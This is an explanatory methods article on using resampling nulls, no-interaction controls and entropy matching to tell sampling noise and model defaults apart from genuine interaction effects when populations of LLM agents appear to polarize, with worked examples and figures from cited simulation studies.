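# Null models for telling sampling noise from interaction-driven polarization in populations of LLM agents

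## What has to be explained when a population of LLM agents polarizes

A population of large language model (LLM) agents is a group of simulated people who exchange messages written by an LLM. The experimenter gives each agent a persona, shows it some of what the others have written, and asks for its opinion at intervals. Social scientists use these populations as cheap stand-ins for human publics. Engineers build similar groups to debate a question or check one another's work, and worry that the agents will stop being independent.

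Researchers often report that populations of LLM agents polarize, which can mean that the agents split into camps, settle on one view, or drift to the end of the scale. The agents may have influenced one another, but much the same pattern can appear without any conversation. Language models sample their answers at random, personas can introduce disagreement from the start, and the underlying model has leanings of its own. Researchers can use null models to tell these causes apart. A null model keeps chosen features of an experiment and removes the cause under test, so its results show what to expect without that cause.

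### One run from start to finish

*Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) describes a fairly typical simulation, in which ten agents discuss whether governments should subsidize electric vehicles. The agents are all the same model and differ only in their prompts. Each prompt contains a one-sentence persona (one agent is a rural mechanic who doubts that the cars are practical) and a starting stance. The ten stances are evenly spaced from −0.8 to +0.8, on a scale where −1 means that subsidies are a waste and +1 that they are urgent.

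In each round, every agent first writes a statement after reading those from the previous round. It then rates its agreement with six survey items from 1 to 7, and a fixed formula converts the ratings into one opinion score between −1 and +1. The agent's own recent opinions are added to its prompt, which gives it a kind of memory. No rule in the software sets how far an agent should move, so an "update" is whatever the model writes next given the longer prompt. A run lasts 20 rounds and produces one opinion per agent per round. The main condition has five runs for each model.

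Other studies change nearly every part of this design. Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, placed 25 agents on a network where each agent reads only its neighbors, and used a second model to judge each stance from the text. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, let two agents talk and asked for their opinions after each step. They kept the question out of the conversation's memory so that measuring opinions could not affect the rest of the conversation. In the ten-agent design, measuring can affect later steps because the agents see their own past opinions.

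The run is the independent unit for statistics. Ten agents that have read one another's messages for 20 rounds are not ten independent observations, because one odd remark in round 2 can shift all their opinions. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) follows this rule, using 30 runs per condition, each with its own random seed.

### Why identical prompts give different answers

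A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software then draws one. Temperature is the setting that controls how random the draw is. If the model gives option $i$ a raw score $z_i$, the probability of drawing it at temperature $T$, as *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) sets it out, is

$$P(i,T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

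Suppose a model can answer only "agree" or "disagree", and "agree" scores one point higher. The model answers "agree" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5, and about 97% at 0.3. If ten agents have identical prompts and a temperature of 1, sampling noise alone will produce some disagreement in about 96% of runs, before any agent has read another's output.

At temperature 0 a model should always choose the top-scoring option, but in practice it does not quite do so. Anthropic's *Glossary* warns that identical inputs may still produce different outputs. Part of the reason is that providers process requests in batches and on different machines, and the scores themselves vary slightly. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models economics problems five times each at temperature 0, and on average the final answer changed about twice in every three such series. *On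 Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that success rates varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across ten repeats of the same evaluation, with no less variation at temperature 0. Some models no longer let the experimenter control the temperature. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, ignores the setting, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*.

A high temperature also does not supply opinions that the model lacks. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a model at temperature 1 gave the maximum rating on every trial of one type, while human raters differed. Responses from copies of one model are draws from one distribution, or from one distribution per persona, so their spread is a poor substitute for the differences between people, even when it matches them in size.

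### Three patterns and how to measure them

A split is a population divided into separate opinion camps. A simple measure is the distance between camp means: the average opinion of everyone above neutral minus the average of everyone below. Convergence is a fall over time in dispersion, the standard deviation of opinions across the agents of one run. Drift to extremes is a rise in the mean absolute opinion, which is the average distance from neutral. For opinions $x_1,\dots,x_N$ with mean $\bar{x}$, and with $\bar{x}_+$ and $\bar{x}_-$ for the two camp means,

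$$s=\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{N}\textstyle\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2},\qquad d=\bar{x}_+-\bar{x}_-,\qquad E=\tfrac{1}{N}\textstyle\sum_i |x_i|.$$

Take six invented agents on a scale from −2 to +2.

| Round | Opinions | Dispersion $s$ | Camp distance $d$ | Mean absolute opinion $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1, −1, −1, +1, +1, +1 | 1.00 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | −1, +1, +1, +1, +1, +2 | 0.90 | 2.2 | 1.17 |
| 10 | +2, +2, +2, +2, +2, +2 | 0 | undefined | 2.00 |

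Between rounds 1 and 5, two opponents change sides and one supporter becomes more extreme. Dispersion falls, so the population is converging, but the camps are also further apart and the average agent is more extreme. A researcher who measured only one of these changes would miss the other two. By round 10, all the agents hold the same position, the most extreme one available.

The camp distance is the least trustworthy of the three. It counts a lone holdout as a camp, which is why *From Heard to Lived Opinions* (2026) builds the balance of group sizes into its index. It also increases with spread when there are no camps. If six opinions are equally spaced from −2 to +2, the means of the lower and upper halves are 2.4 apart. That is more than the distance between the two tight groups in round 1, even though the middle gap is no wider than the others, so the histogram is worth checking too.

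Papers also use the word "polarization" for different things. *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026) follows the usual convention, in which polarization means opinions cluster around two opposing poles, fragmentation means there are more than two clusters, and consensus means everyone shares a single view. But the "Polarization Index" in *Towards Simulating Social Influence Dynamics with LLM-based Multi-agents* (2025) is the mean absolute opinion, so round 10 would get the highest possible score. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) studies agents who choose a name for an object, and its "polarization" reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when everyone uses the same name. Both quantities are legitimate to measure, but a reader who assumes either one measures a split will get the finding backwards.

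### Six causes that can produce the same picture

The six agents could have moved from the first row to the last because of sampling noise, their personas, the model's pull toward its default answers, repeated questioning, a tendency to agree with the wording of the question, or contact with other agents.

Sampling noise alone can shift a small population a fair amount. The noise also spreads between agents because, as Tanaka points out, one agent's arbitrary draw becomes the next agent's evidence.

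Personas are the most obvious source of a split. An experimenter who writes five enthusiasts and five skeptics into the prompts will find two camps in round 1. Personas built from survey answers can also cause a split, though less obviously. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) points out that surveys do not measure how much each answer matters to the respondent, so these personas make every answer equally important and always active. Someone with a faint preference on gun control can end up represented by an agent whose self-description includes gun control.

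Default pull is the tendency of agents to move toward the opinion the model gives when asked alone. Brockers and colleagues call it topic bias. If the model leans to +2, all six agents may end there whether or not they interact. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026) describes the same ambiguity in contests between two sides, where the winner may have persuaded better or just started nearer to the model's own position.

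Repeated questioning alone can strengthen or weaken an agent's opinions, even if the model has no initial leaning and the agent never interacts with others. By round 20, the prompt may contain many of the agent's own earlier answers, and the model continues from that text.

Some models also tend to answer "agree" whatever the statement is. Brockers and colleagues check for this by asking about each statement and its negation, such as "the earth is flat" and "the earth is not flat". The electric-vehicle survey has three items for subsidies and three against, so an agent that rates all six with a 7 scores 0. This scoring avoids mistaking blanket agreement for strong support, but it treats it as neutrality, so a population drifting toward blanket agreement would appear to converge. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues found identical ratings on all six items in only 1 to 1.5% of surveys, so this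 probably made little difference in their data.

The remaining cause is contact between agents, which most of these studies set out to find. Contact is broader than persuasion, because seeing a number can move an agent's answer about as much as hearing a peer's opinion. In an experiment in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (Yang, 2026), a DeepSeek model's answer moved by 0.47 points for each point of change in another agent's stated opinion, and by 0.50 points when the number was not attributed to an agent.

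### What contact would do by itself

Three older models of human opinion give contact a definite mathematical form. In the DeGroot model, from 1974, each agent's next opinion is a weighted average of the opinions around it, and in a connected network everyone ends up agreeing. *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025) notes the weakness of this, which is that it leaves no room for resistance to change. The Friedkin–Johnsen model, from 1990, ties each agent to its starting opinion. In the compact form that Yang uses,

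$$x(t+1)=\gamma\,W x(t)+(1-\gamma)\,x(0),$$

where $W$ records how much weight each agent gives to each other agent and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the susceptibility to influence. Disagreement can last, because the starting opinions never lose their hold. In bounded-confidence models, agents average only with those whose opinions lie within a set distance of their own, and a small distance leaves several clusters.

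All three models work by averaging, and an average cannot lie outside the range of its inputs. Six agents that start at −1 and +1 will never reach +2 under any of these models, so if LLM agents do, something other than averaging is involved. The default pull is a plausible cause. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) adds to the Friedkin–Johnsen model a term that draws each agent toward an innate opinion. In most of its settings, this term was the second largest, with a weight between 0.17 and 0.37.

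### What it means to reject a null model

To use a null model, a researcher decides what to remove, generates many results from what is left, and checks whether the real result stands out from them. Tanaka takes the idea from population genetics, where biologists use chance drift as the baseline for detecting natural selection.

A null model with the wrong odds can make a discussion appear to cause agreement. Suppose six agents must choose between +1 and −1, and all six are on the same side after a discussion. Six isolated agents who each picked a side at even odds would be unanimous about 3% of the time ($2\times 0.5^6$), so a researcher using this null rejects it and credits the discussion. But this null assumes both that the agents choose independently and that the odds are even. If the model, asked alone, answers +1 nine times out of ten, six isolated agents are unanimous 53% of the time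 ($0.9^6$), and the discussion may have had no effect.

Rejecting a null model rules out only the explanations that model includes. The fair-coin null included sampling noise but not default pull, so default pull remains a possible explanation. Resampling isolated agents, questioning agents who never meet, and shuffling who talks to whom each keep and remove different possible causes, so one can seldom replace another.

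### The interaction effect

The quantity of interest is the interaction effect: the difference between an outcome with contact among agents and the outcome of a matched population without it. Matched means the same model, personas, questions, sampling settings and number of rounds. Write $Y_T$ for the average outcome across runs after $T$ rounds, say the final dispersion. Then

$$\text{interaction effect}=Y_T^{\text{contact}}-Y_T^{\text{no contact}}.$$

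Many studies report something else, the change from the first round to the last in populations that talked. If both populations start from the same value $Y_0$, that change has two parts:

$$Y_T^{\text{contact}}-Y_0=\left(Y_T^{\text{contact}}-Y_T^{\text{no contact}}\right)+\left(Y_T^{\text{no contact}}-Y_0\right).$$

The first bracket is the effect of interaction. The second is the change that would have occurred if the agents had been alone, from causes such as the pull toward the model's default answers and repeated questioning. A before-and-after comparison measures only the sum of the two, so adding more runs cannot separate them.

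The change that happens without interaction can be larger than the change interaction causes. In the electric-vehicle experiment, the dispersion of a population running on Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.47 to 0.16 over 20 rounds of discussion. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues also surveyed the same personas for 20 rounds without showing them anyone else's statements, and dispersion fell to 0.14. The interaction effect was therefore +0.02, which is practically zero. With Claude Sonnet 5, dispersion fell from 0.47 to 0.36 with discussion but ended about 0.09 lower still without it, so discussion seems to have kept the agents apart even though dispersion fell overall. These figures are rough because they come from only three to five runs per condition. The agents without discussion also wrote no statements, so the difference between conditions includes any effect of writing as well as of reading.

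## Resampling isolated agents: how much polarization chance produces

Suppose ten agents finish a discussion with their opinions spread across the scale. To find out how much of that spread is due to chance, a researcher can run the ten starting prompts through the model a thousand times without the discussion. The polarization scores of these synthetic populations form the resampling null, which shows how much polarization arises from sampling noise when the agents don't interact.

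### The procedure

1. Save every agent's starting prompt, persona included, and the wording of the question.
2. Keep the experiment's model version, temperature and other sampling settings. Keep the number of calls behind each answer too, because a score that averages six separate ratings is less noisy than a single rating.
3. Send each prompt in a fresh session and record the answer. One answer per agent makes one synthetic population.
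4. Compute the polarization measure for that population, using the experiment's own code.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a thousand times or more.
6. Count the synthetic populations that score at least as high as the population that talked. If 12 of 1,000 do, the p-value is (12 + 1)/(1,000 + 1), or about 0.013.

With ten agents, this takes 10,000 calls. Collecting perhaps 100 answers per agent once and drawing all the synthetic populations from that stock takes fewer calls.

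The lesser-known settings in step 2 can matter. One is top-p, which discards the least likely tokens before the draw. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), where models picked one of 30 numbers, it usually made little difference. But for one model at temperature 0.7, a top-p of 0.95 raised the share of the most common number from 58% to 80% on one type of hardware, and to only 68% on another. The model behind a commercial service can also change without notice. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that OpenAI warns of this and returns a "fingerprint" with each answer to help users track changes. It therefore makes sense to log the fingerprint and to collect the null on the same days as the experiment.

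This null uses the same model, personas and question as the experiment, so it accounts for sampling noise, disagreement that the personas introduce, and any lean in the model's first answer. It doesn't account for changes over time, because an agent that answered 20 times during the experiment answers only once here. A final-round score outside the null could therefore come from repeated questioning or a pull toward the model's default answer as easily as from interaction between agents.

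### A worked example

Ten agents have the same prompt and answer on a scale from −2 to +2. Asked alone, the model gives the five answers, from lowest to highest, with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The average answer is 0, so the model has no lean. The variance of one answer is

$$\sigma^2=0.1(-2)^2+0.2(-1)^2+0.4(0)^2+0.2(1)^2+0.1(2)^2=1.2.$$

The mean of ten independent answers has a variance of $1.2/10=0.12$, so the group mean has a standard deviation of about 0.35 across draws. A mean of 0.7 or more in either direction, which looks like a clear lean, occurs in about 6% of synthetic populations.

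If the researcher surveys the group twice, both waves are noisy, so the change between them has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.12+0.12}$, or about 0.49, and a shift of at least one scale point happens about 5% of the time. Dispersion averages about 1.0, but two draws from the same ten prompts typically differ by 0.3, enough to look like convergence or divergence.

### Measures that chance inflates

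Since the model has no lean, the group mean should average out at 0, and it does. The absolute value of the group mean does not. Chance pushes the mean to one side or the other, and taking the absolute value counts both as extremity, so the errors cannot cancel. For $N$ agents without a lean, the expected value is roughly

$$\mathbb{E}\,|\bar{x}|\approx\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi N}},$$

which is 0.28 for ten agents, 0.14 for forty and 0.03 for a thousand. A researcher who compares groups of different sizes on this measure will find that the small groups are more extreme, whatever the agents said to one another.

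*Towards Simulating Social Influence Dynamics with LLM-based Multi-agents* computes its polarization index by averaging the absolute values of individual agents' opinions, which avoids that dependence on group size. But the index is still 0.8 in the worked example, where every agent is neutral on average. The paper uses the change in the index between two rounds to detect rising polarization, and in the example that change would vary by about 0.33 by chance.

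Measures of a split do worse. The camp distance averages 2.67 in the worked example, although the distribution has a single peak at neutral and no camps. Gaps in small samples also inflate cluster counts. If a cluster is a set of neighboring answers with an empty answer on either side, about 16% of the ten-agent populations break into two or more clusters. With 100 agents this practically never happens. The average count is always too high because no sample can have fewer than one cluster to offset those with extra clusters.

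Network researchers found the same problem earlier. *Separating Polarization from Noise* (2021) scored 203 real networks for polarization, then scored randomized versions in which everyone kept the same number of connections. In some cases the randomized network scored higher than the real one. The paper proposes "denoised" scores as a correction. A similar correction for LLM populations is to subtract the resampling null's average from the observed score before interpreting it.

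Sums of absolute changes accumulate noise in the same way. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, gave eight copies of one model a short personality questionnaire before and after 30 rounds of conversation about a grant budget. They defined drift as the sum of the absolute changes in five traits. An agent that answers twice at temperature 0.7 will show some drift even without conversation, so they compared the result with two baselines. The agents that talked drifted 0.92 points more than isolated agents with the same private briefing documents, but only 0.49 more than isolated agents with no briefing. The second baseline comes from three runs and may be inaccurate, but the difference between the two results is a good reason to resample from exactly the prompts that the talking agents started with.

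### Noise within agents, differences between agents

When agents have different personas, some of the spread is real disagreement, and one answer per agent cannot show how much. Asking each agent $k$ times, in separate sessions, can. The variance of the agents' average answers is then

$$\text{observed variance}=\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{k},$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between agents' true averages and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance of one agent's repeated answers. Say ten personas answer five times each. The agents' averages have a variance of 0.54, and each agent's own answers have a variance of 1.2. Noise contributes 1.2/5 = 0.24 to the first figure, which leaves 0.30 for real differences. In a single round of answers the variance would be 0.30 + 1.2 = 1.5, and four fifths of it would be noise.

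*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) applies this split to simulated survey respondents. It expresses both parts as a fraction of the variance among matched human respondents, which shows how large the variation from repeated asking is on a human scale. It also reports the intraclass correlation, $\sigma_b^2/(\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2)$, which is 1 when every persona gives the same answer each time and 0.2 in the example above. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) drew three texts per persona and measured features of the language. The average correlation ranged from 0.505 for Qwen3-4B to 0.166 for MiniMax-M2-Her, so real models can be as noisy as the example. More than 80% of the variation in MiniMax-M2-Her's texts was noise. Opinions might be steadier than these language features, but a researcher would have to check.

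The split also affects how to build the synthetic populations. If every run of the experiment uses the same ten personas, each persona's answers should be resampled from its own distribution, and the group mean then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1.2/10}$, about 0.35. Drawing ten answers at random from a single pool uses the total variance of 1.5 and gives 0.39. That null is too wide and will hide small real effects. Pooling makes sense only when each run recruits new personas from a larger set.

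### Agents picked for their extreme answers

A researcher testing whether discussion moderates extreme agents might follow those that first answered +2. In the worked example, these agents average 0 when asked again, so they seem to have moderated by two points without any discussion. The agents that first answered 0 seem to radicalize, since their mean absolute opinion rises from 0 to 0.8.

This is regression to the mean. An extreme first answer is partly an extreme persona and partly an extreme draw, and only the persona carries over. With an intraclass correlation of $\rho$ and an overall mean of $\mu$, the best linear prediction of the second answer is

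$$\mu+\rho\,(x_1-\mu).$$

At a correlation of 0.2, the agents who answered +2 should average +0.4 the next time.

One remedy is to use one set of answers to pick the agents and a fresh set to measure where they start. Another is to start the comparison group from the same statements. Fadel and colleagues generated the first round of statements once and used it for both the agents that went on to talk and those that stayed alone, so any round 1 statements that were extreme by chance tend to be followed by less extreme ones in both groups. The same problem arises when a researcher tries out twenty topics and keeps the most polarized for the main experiment.

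### Why temperature zero does not help

Some noise remains even at temperature 0 because other users' traffic on the same server can change an answer (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026). The top choice flips when the two best options are nearly tied (*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, 2026). *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) similarly finds that numerical variation hardly affects tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but matters for those between 0.2 and 0.8. This noise therefore mainly affects undecided agents, who are also the most likely to appear to have changed sides.

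More seriously, temperature 0 hides the distribution of answers, which is also the general complaint in *Stochastic CHAOS*. All ten agents in the worked example would answer 0 every time. A persona that favors one side 51% to 49% would look as committed as one that favors it 99% to 1%. The null then has almost no width, so any change counts as an effect.

Zheng and colleagues repeated their questionnaire at temperature 0, using the saved conversations. Isolated agents had the same prompt both times and showed zero drift, while agents that had talked drifted by 1.23 points in the grant scenario. Drift was positive in all eight runs, but it is a sum of absolute changes, so it can't be negative, and any addition to the prompt might shift an answer or two. The signed scores are better evidence because extraversion and neuroticism both rose in all eight runs, which random flips would not readily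 produce. The conversations were still sampled at temperature 0.7, so the deterministic questionnaire removes measurement noise but not sampling noise in the conversations.

### Equal temperature, unequal randomness

The randomness of an agent's answers can change even at a constant temperature. The model described earlier scores "agree" one point above "disagree", so it answers "agree" 73% of the time at temperature 1. If a long conversation widens the gap to three points, it answers "agree" 95% of the time at the same temperature. Ten such agents are then unanimous in 62% of draws, up from 4%.

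A conversation can also flatten the distribution, for example by supplying good arguments on both sides. Length alone may contribute. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) cites a 2020 finding that the randomness of each step increases as a model's text gets longer. Models also differ. In every pair of models that *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* measured, training a model to follow instructions made its choice of number more predictable, and some models nearly always picked the same one.

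Researchers can measure randomness directly as entropy,

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i,$$

which is 0 when one answer is certain and largest when all are equally likely. In the two-option case the conversation lowers it from 0.58 to 0.19. To match on entropy, a researcher freezes each agent's prompt at the end of the discussion, asks the question many times from that frozen state, and computes $H$. The researcher then adjusts the temperature of the isolated agent until its entropy is the same, and resamples. Here a temperature of one third does it. The isolated agents now also agree in 62% of draws, and the unanimity no longer stands out from the null.

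Finding the right temperature takes trial and error. *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (2025) found that entropy stays flat over a range of temperatures and then rises sharply. In longer answers, entropy can even fall as temperature rises. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) constructs a small language model in which raising the temperature at each token lowers the entropy of the whole text. This can happen if an unlikely first word leads to a nearly fixed continuation.

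It also matters which entropy the researcher matches. For opinions, the relevant one is the entropy of the final answer, because a model can word the same opinion in many ways. *ERGO* (2025) instead averages entropy over all the tokens in a turn, which includes variation in wording. Even the entropy of the final answer ignores how far apart the answers are. An agent that picks −2 or +2 with equal odds has the same entropy as one that picks 0 or +1 with equal odds, but the variance of its answers is 16 times as large.

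The main drawback of matching is that it may remove part of the effect the researcher is looking for. If an agent became certain because nine others agreed with it, its certainty is an effect of interaction, and a null that copies the certainty hides that effect. Zheng and colleagues treat the history and memory created by a conversation as routes through which interaction acts, so they include their influence in the effect of interaction. That seems right for testing whether contact changed the outcome. Entropy matching tests the narrower question of whether contact did anything besides change how sure the agents were. A study that can run both tests should report both.

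### How much whole runs differ

Resampling isolated agents shows how much populations vary when their agents never talk. Populations that talk can vary more from run to run, because an odd remark changes the replies, which change later replies. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) describes how small local differences compound into quite different group outcomes. For example, ten agents might end unanimously at +2 in half the runs and at −2 in the other half. Each run would fall far outside the resampling null, but interaction would not push opinions in a consistent direction, so the researcher needs the average across runs as well as the spread.

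The most thorough measurement of that spread comes from *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, in which Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025) simulated a technology forum modeled on part of Voat, a defunct site similar to Reddit. They ran the simulation 30 times with identical settings, changing only the random seed. Each run started with 50 agents and lasted 30 simulated days, during which about 610 users passed through.

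| Measure | Mean over 30 runs | Standard deviation | As share of mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | 904 | 46 | 5% |
| Average toxicity of posts and comments | 0.143 | 0.016 | 11% |
| Toxicity exceeded by the worst 10% | 0.654 | 0.098 | 15% |
| Pairs of users who interact more than once | 5.9% | 1.1 points | 19% |
| Clustering of the network | 0.017 | 0.005 | about 30% |

The paper describes variability as low, below 12% of the mean, which is true of its main measures. Measures of extremes and of who interacts with whom vary more, and those are closer to what a study of polarization would use. The forum may also vary less than other simulations, because its agents had no memory of their own through which a chance remark could affect later behavior. The study didn't measure opinions, so none of these figures can serve as a null for opinion measures.

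Temperature made little difference in shorter runs at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The only clear change was 15.5% more posts per user at 0.3, whereas neutral personas cut average toxicity by 47%. Real months on Voat varied far more than simulated ones, with a standard deviation of 263 comments around a mean of 733, so the consistency across the thirty runs may not hold for the community being simulated.

In *SOCIOVERSE2*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used run-to-run spread as a standard for judging LLM agents. They ran ten classic simulations with hand-written rules ten times each and scored every run by how close it came to the ten-run average, with 1 as a perfect match. The rule-based runs averaged 0.911, which they treat as the best any substitute could do given the randomness of the simulations. Versions with LLM agents, run three times per task at temperature 0.7, scored 0.900 with DeepSeek-V3,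 0.898 with GPT-4o and 0.885 with Qwen3-235B.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the LLMs because each rule-based run was included in the average it was scored against. A fresh run of the same rules would deviate about 11% more and score around 0.90, level with the two best models. Runs that vary less than the originals can also land closer to the average, so the rule-based score of 0.911 isn't a ceiling. On the opinion task, all three models equaled or beat the rule-based runs, though both the models and the rule-based runs had their lowest scores there. That task measures the final number of opinion clusters, which jumps by a whole unit after a small disturbance.

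Most studies have far fewer runs. In *Multilingual Agent-Based World Modeling for Social Science*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated discussions of foreign trade among agents from several countries, three times each, and scored attitudes from 0 to 2. South Korean agents moved from about 0.8 to 0.3, a shift much too large to be sampling noise given a standard deviation between runs of 0.024. American agents stayed between 1.0 and 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.103, so their small movements could easily be sampling noise. Three runs also give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. If run outcomes follow a bell curve, the true value for the American agents could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.65.

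Even 20 runs can be too few to show which of two outcomes populations favor. *ODD+LLM* (2026) repeated an experiment in which agents settle on one of two names, M or Q. Single agents leaned toward M, but the populations chose M in only 7 of 20 runs. The paper attributes the reversal to chance, which is plausible, since 20 flips of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about 26% of the time. When the researchers rewrote the prompt in the first person, all 20 populations chose M.

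## Agents that never meet: the no-interaction control over time

Resampling misses changes over time because each agent answers only once. A no-interaction control captures these changes. Its agents have the same personas and memory as those in the interacting population and answer the same questions on the same schedule, but they never see anything from one another. Apart from sampling noise, any change over the rounds must come from repeated questioning, from agents rereading their own answers, or from the model's tendency to move toward its default views.

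Rereading matters because small changes compound. Suppose that each time an isolated agent answers, it keeps a fraction $\varphi$ of its distance from the model's default opinion $m$:

$$x_{t+1}-m=\varphi\,(x_t-m).$$

If all the agents share the same default, their dispersion after $T$ rounds is $\varphi^T$ times its starting value. With $\varphi=0.94$, a dispersion of 0.47 falls to 0.14 in 20 rounds. If agents instead slightly exaggerate their earlier answers, with $\varphi=1.012$, the same dispersion grows to 0.60. Either tendency would be hard to detect by asking each agent only twice.

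The control also takes little extra computation to extend, because agents that never meet are independent of one another. If each of ten personas has three isolated histories, a researcher can pick one history per persona and build $3^{10}$, or 59,049, populations without contact. These populations reuse the same 30 histories, so their spread is approximate, but it is more informative than the spread of only three populations.

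### Early versions, with people and with GPT-3.5

Psychologists had the same problem in the 1960s, when experiments suggested that people take bigger risks after a group discussion. Simply answering a questionnaire a second time might change people's answers, so some experiments had a comparison group fill it in twice without a discussion in between. Others had people study the problems alone, in case private thought was enough to change their answers.

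*Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal et al., 2023) used similar controls for LLM populations. The ten agents ran on GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, and started with opinions spread evenly from −2 to +2. In each of 100 steps, one agent wrote a tweet about a claim, and another read it and reported its new opinion. All 15 claims had a known answer, and each had a true and a false version. For example, one version said that global warming is real and the other that it is a hoax.

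The interacting agents moved toward the truth, with their average opinion ending at −1.33 for false claims and +0.52 for true ones, while dispersion fell from about 1.5 to 0.60 and 0.66. Isolated agents also moved toward the accepted truth in the first control, where each agent kept its persona and gave ten reports alone, about as many as an average agent gives in 100 steps. The shift therefore does not by itself show that the agents corrected each other's errors. In the second control, the model gave ten reports with neither a persona nor any interaction, which shows its default opinion.

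Chuang and colleagues plotted the controls but did not subtract them from the discussion results, so they did not estimate an interaction effect. A later re-analysis tries to separate mutual influence from the default pull. It is also unclear how much the isolated agents were repeating themselves. The paper describes their reports as independent, and if the agents could not see their earlier reports, the control is closer to resampling than to tracking the same agents over time.

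One discussion run is informative even without a control. All ten agents started at +2, convinced that global warming was a hoax, and ended at an average of −1.3. Because they all started with the same opinion, averaging one another's opinions could not have moved them, and default pull is the obvious explanation.

Chuang and colleagues also told some agents to dismiss any information that contradicted their beliefs. Those populations stayed divided, with a final dispersion of 1.24 for false claims and 1.52 for true ones. Chuang and colleagues call this fragmentation, but dispersion started at about 1.5, so the instruction mostly preserved the disagreement that the experimenters had assigned.

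### Six models, with and without discussion

The electric-vehicle experiment has a much clearer control. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues ran the same ten personas on six models, in discussion and in isolation. The isolated agents only answered the questionnaire each round, and their prompts included their own recent opinions. All populations started at a dispersion of 0.47.

| Model | Final dispersion, discussion | Final dispersion, isolated | Change with discussion | Change alone | Interaction effect |
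|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.34 | 0.60 | −0.13 | +0.13 | −0.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.12 | 0.28 | −0.35 | −0.19 | −0.16 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.21 | 0.35 | −0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.16 | 0.14 | −0.31 | −0.33 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.36 | 0.27 | −0.11 | −0.20 | +0.09 |

The paper gives the isolated values for GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 5, and the other four can be calculated from the interaction effects it reports. Isolated GPT-4.1 agents drifted apart while isolated Opus 5 agents nearly agreed, although both groups had identical personas.

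Judged by the discussion runs alone, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 look like the same case. Both populations converged a little, by 0.13 and 0.11. But the GPT-4.1 agents would have spread out if left alone, so discussion brought them 0.26 closer together. The Sonnet 5 agents would have converged by 0.20, and discussion undid almost half of that:

$$-0.11=(+0.09)+(-0.20).$$

For Sonnet 5, the raw trend and the interaction effect therefore have opposite signs.

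In a variant of the experiment with group labels, final dispersion had a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.05 between runs. If the same holds here, the difference between the means of five discussion runs and three control runs has a standard error of about 0.015 to 0.04. On that assumption, the Sonnet 5 effect of +0.09 is probably real, but the Opus 5 effect of +0.02 could easily be chance.

The no-interaction control also suggests another explanation for the selective-attention result. In one condition, agents chose which peers to listen to. GPT-4.1 agents mostly chose peers who agreed with them and ended at 0.44, more divided than the 0.34 they reached when everyone heard everyone. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues conclude that selective attention holds opinion clusters in place. But agents that hear fewer peers are also closer to being isolated, and isolated GPT-4.1 agents reached 0.60.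 In five of the six models, the result with selective attention lies between the results with full discussion and no discussion. Much of the pattern may therefore come from hearing fewer peers, regardless of which peers the agents chose.

In the variant with group labels, agents belonged to groups based on their starting stance and gave extra weight to their own group. GPT-4.1 ended at 0.58, and the paper says it "polarizes outright." But the isolated GPT-4.1 agents, which had no labels, were at least as spread out, so group identity may only have blocked the moderating effect of discussion. Testing whether it also pushed agents apart would require isolated agents with the same labels.

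### Personas with firmer convictions

Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues repeated the comparison on five of the models using ten committed personas, five strongly for subsidies and five strongly against. One was a climate scientist who considered rapid subsidies a moral necessity, and another was the head of a taxpayers' union. For these agents, they also measured displacement (the average distance between an agent's first and last opinions) and the share of agents that stayed on their assigned side.

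| Model | Dispersion, discussion / isolated | Displacement, discussion / isolated | Stayed on their side, discussion / isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.16 / 0.19 | 100% / 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.71 / 0.67 | 0.17 / 0.11 | 100% / 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.50 / 0.59 | 0.24 / 0.08 | 97% / 100% |
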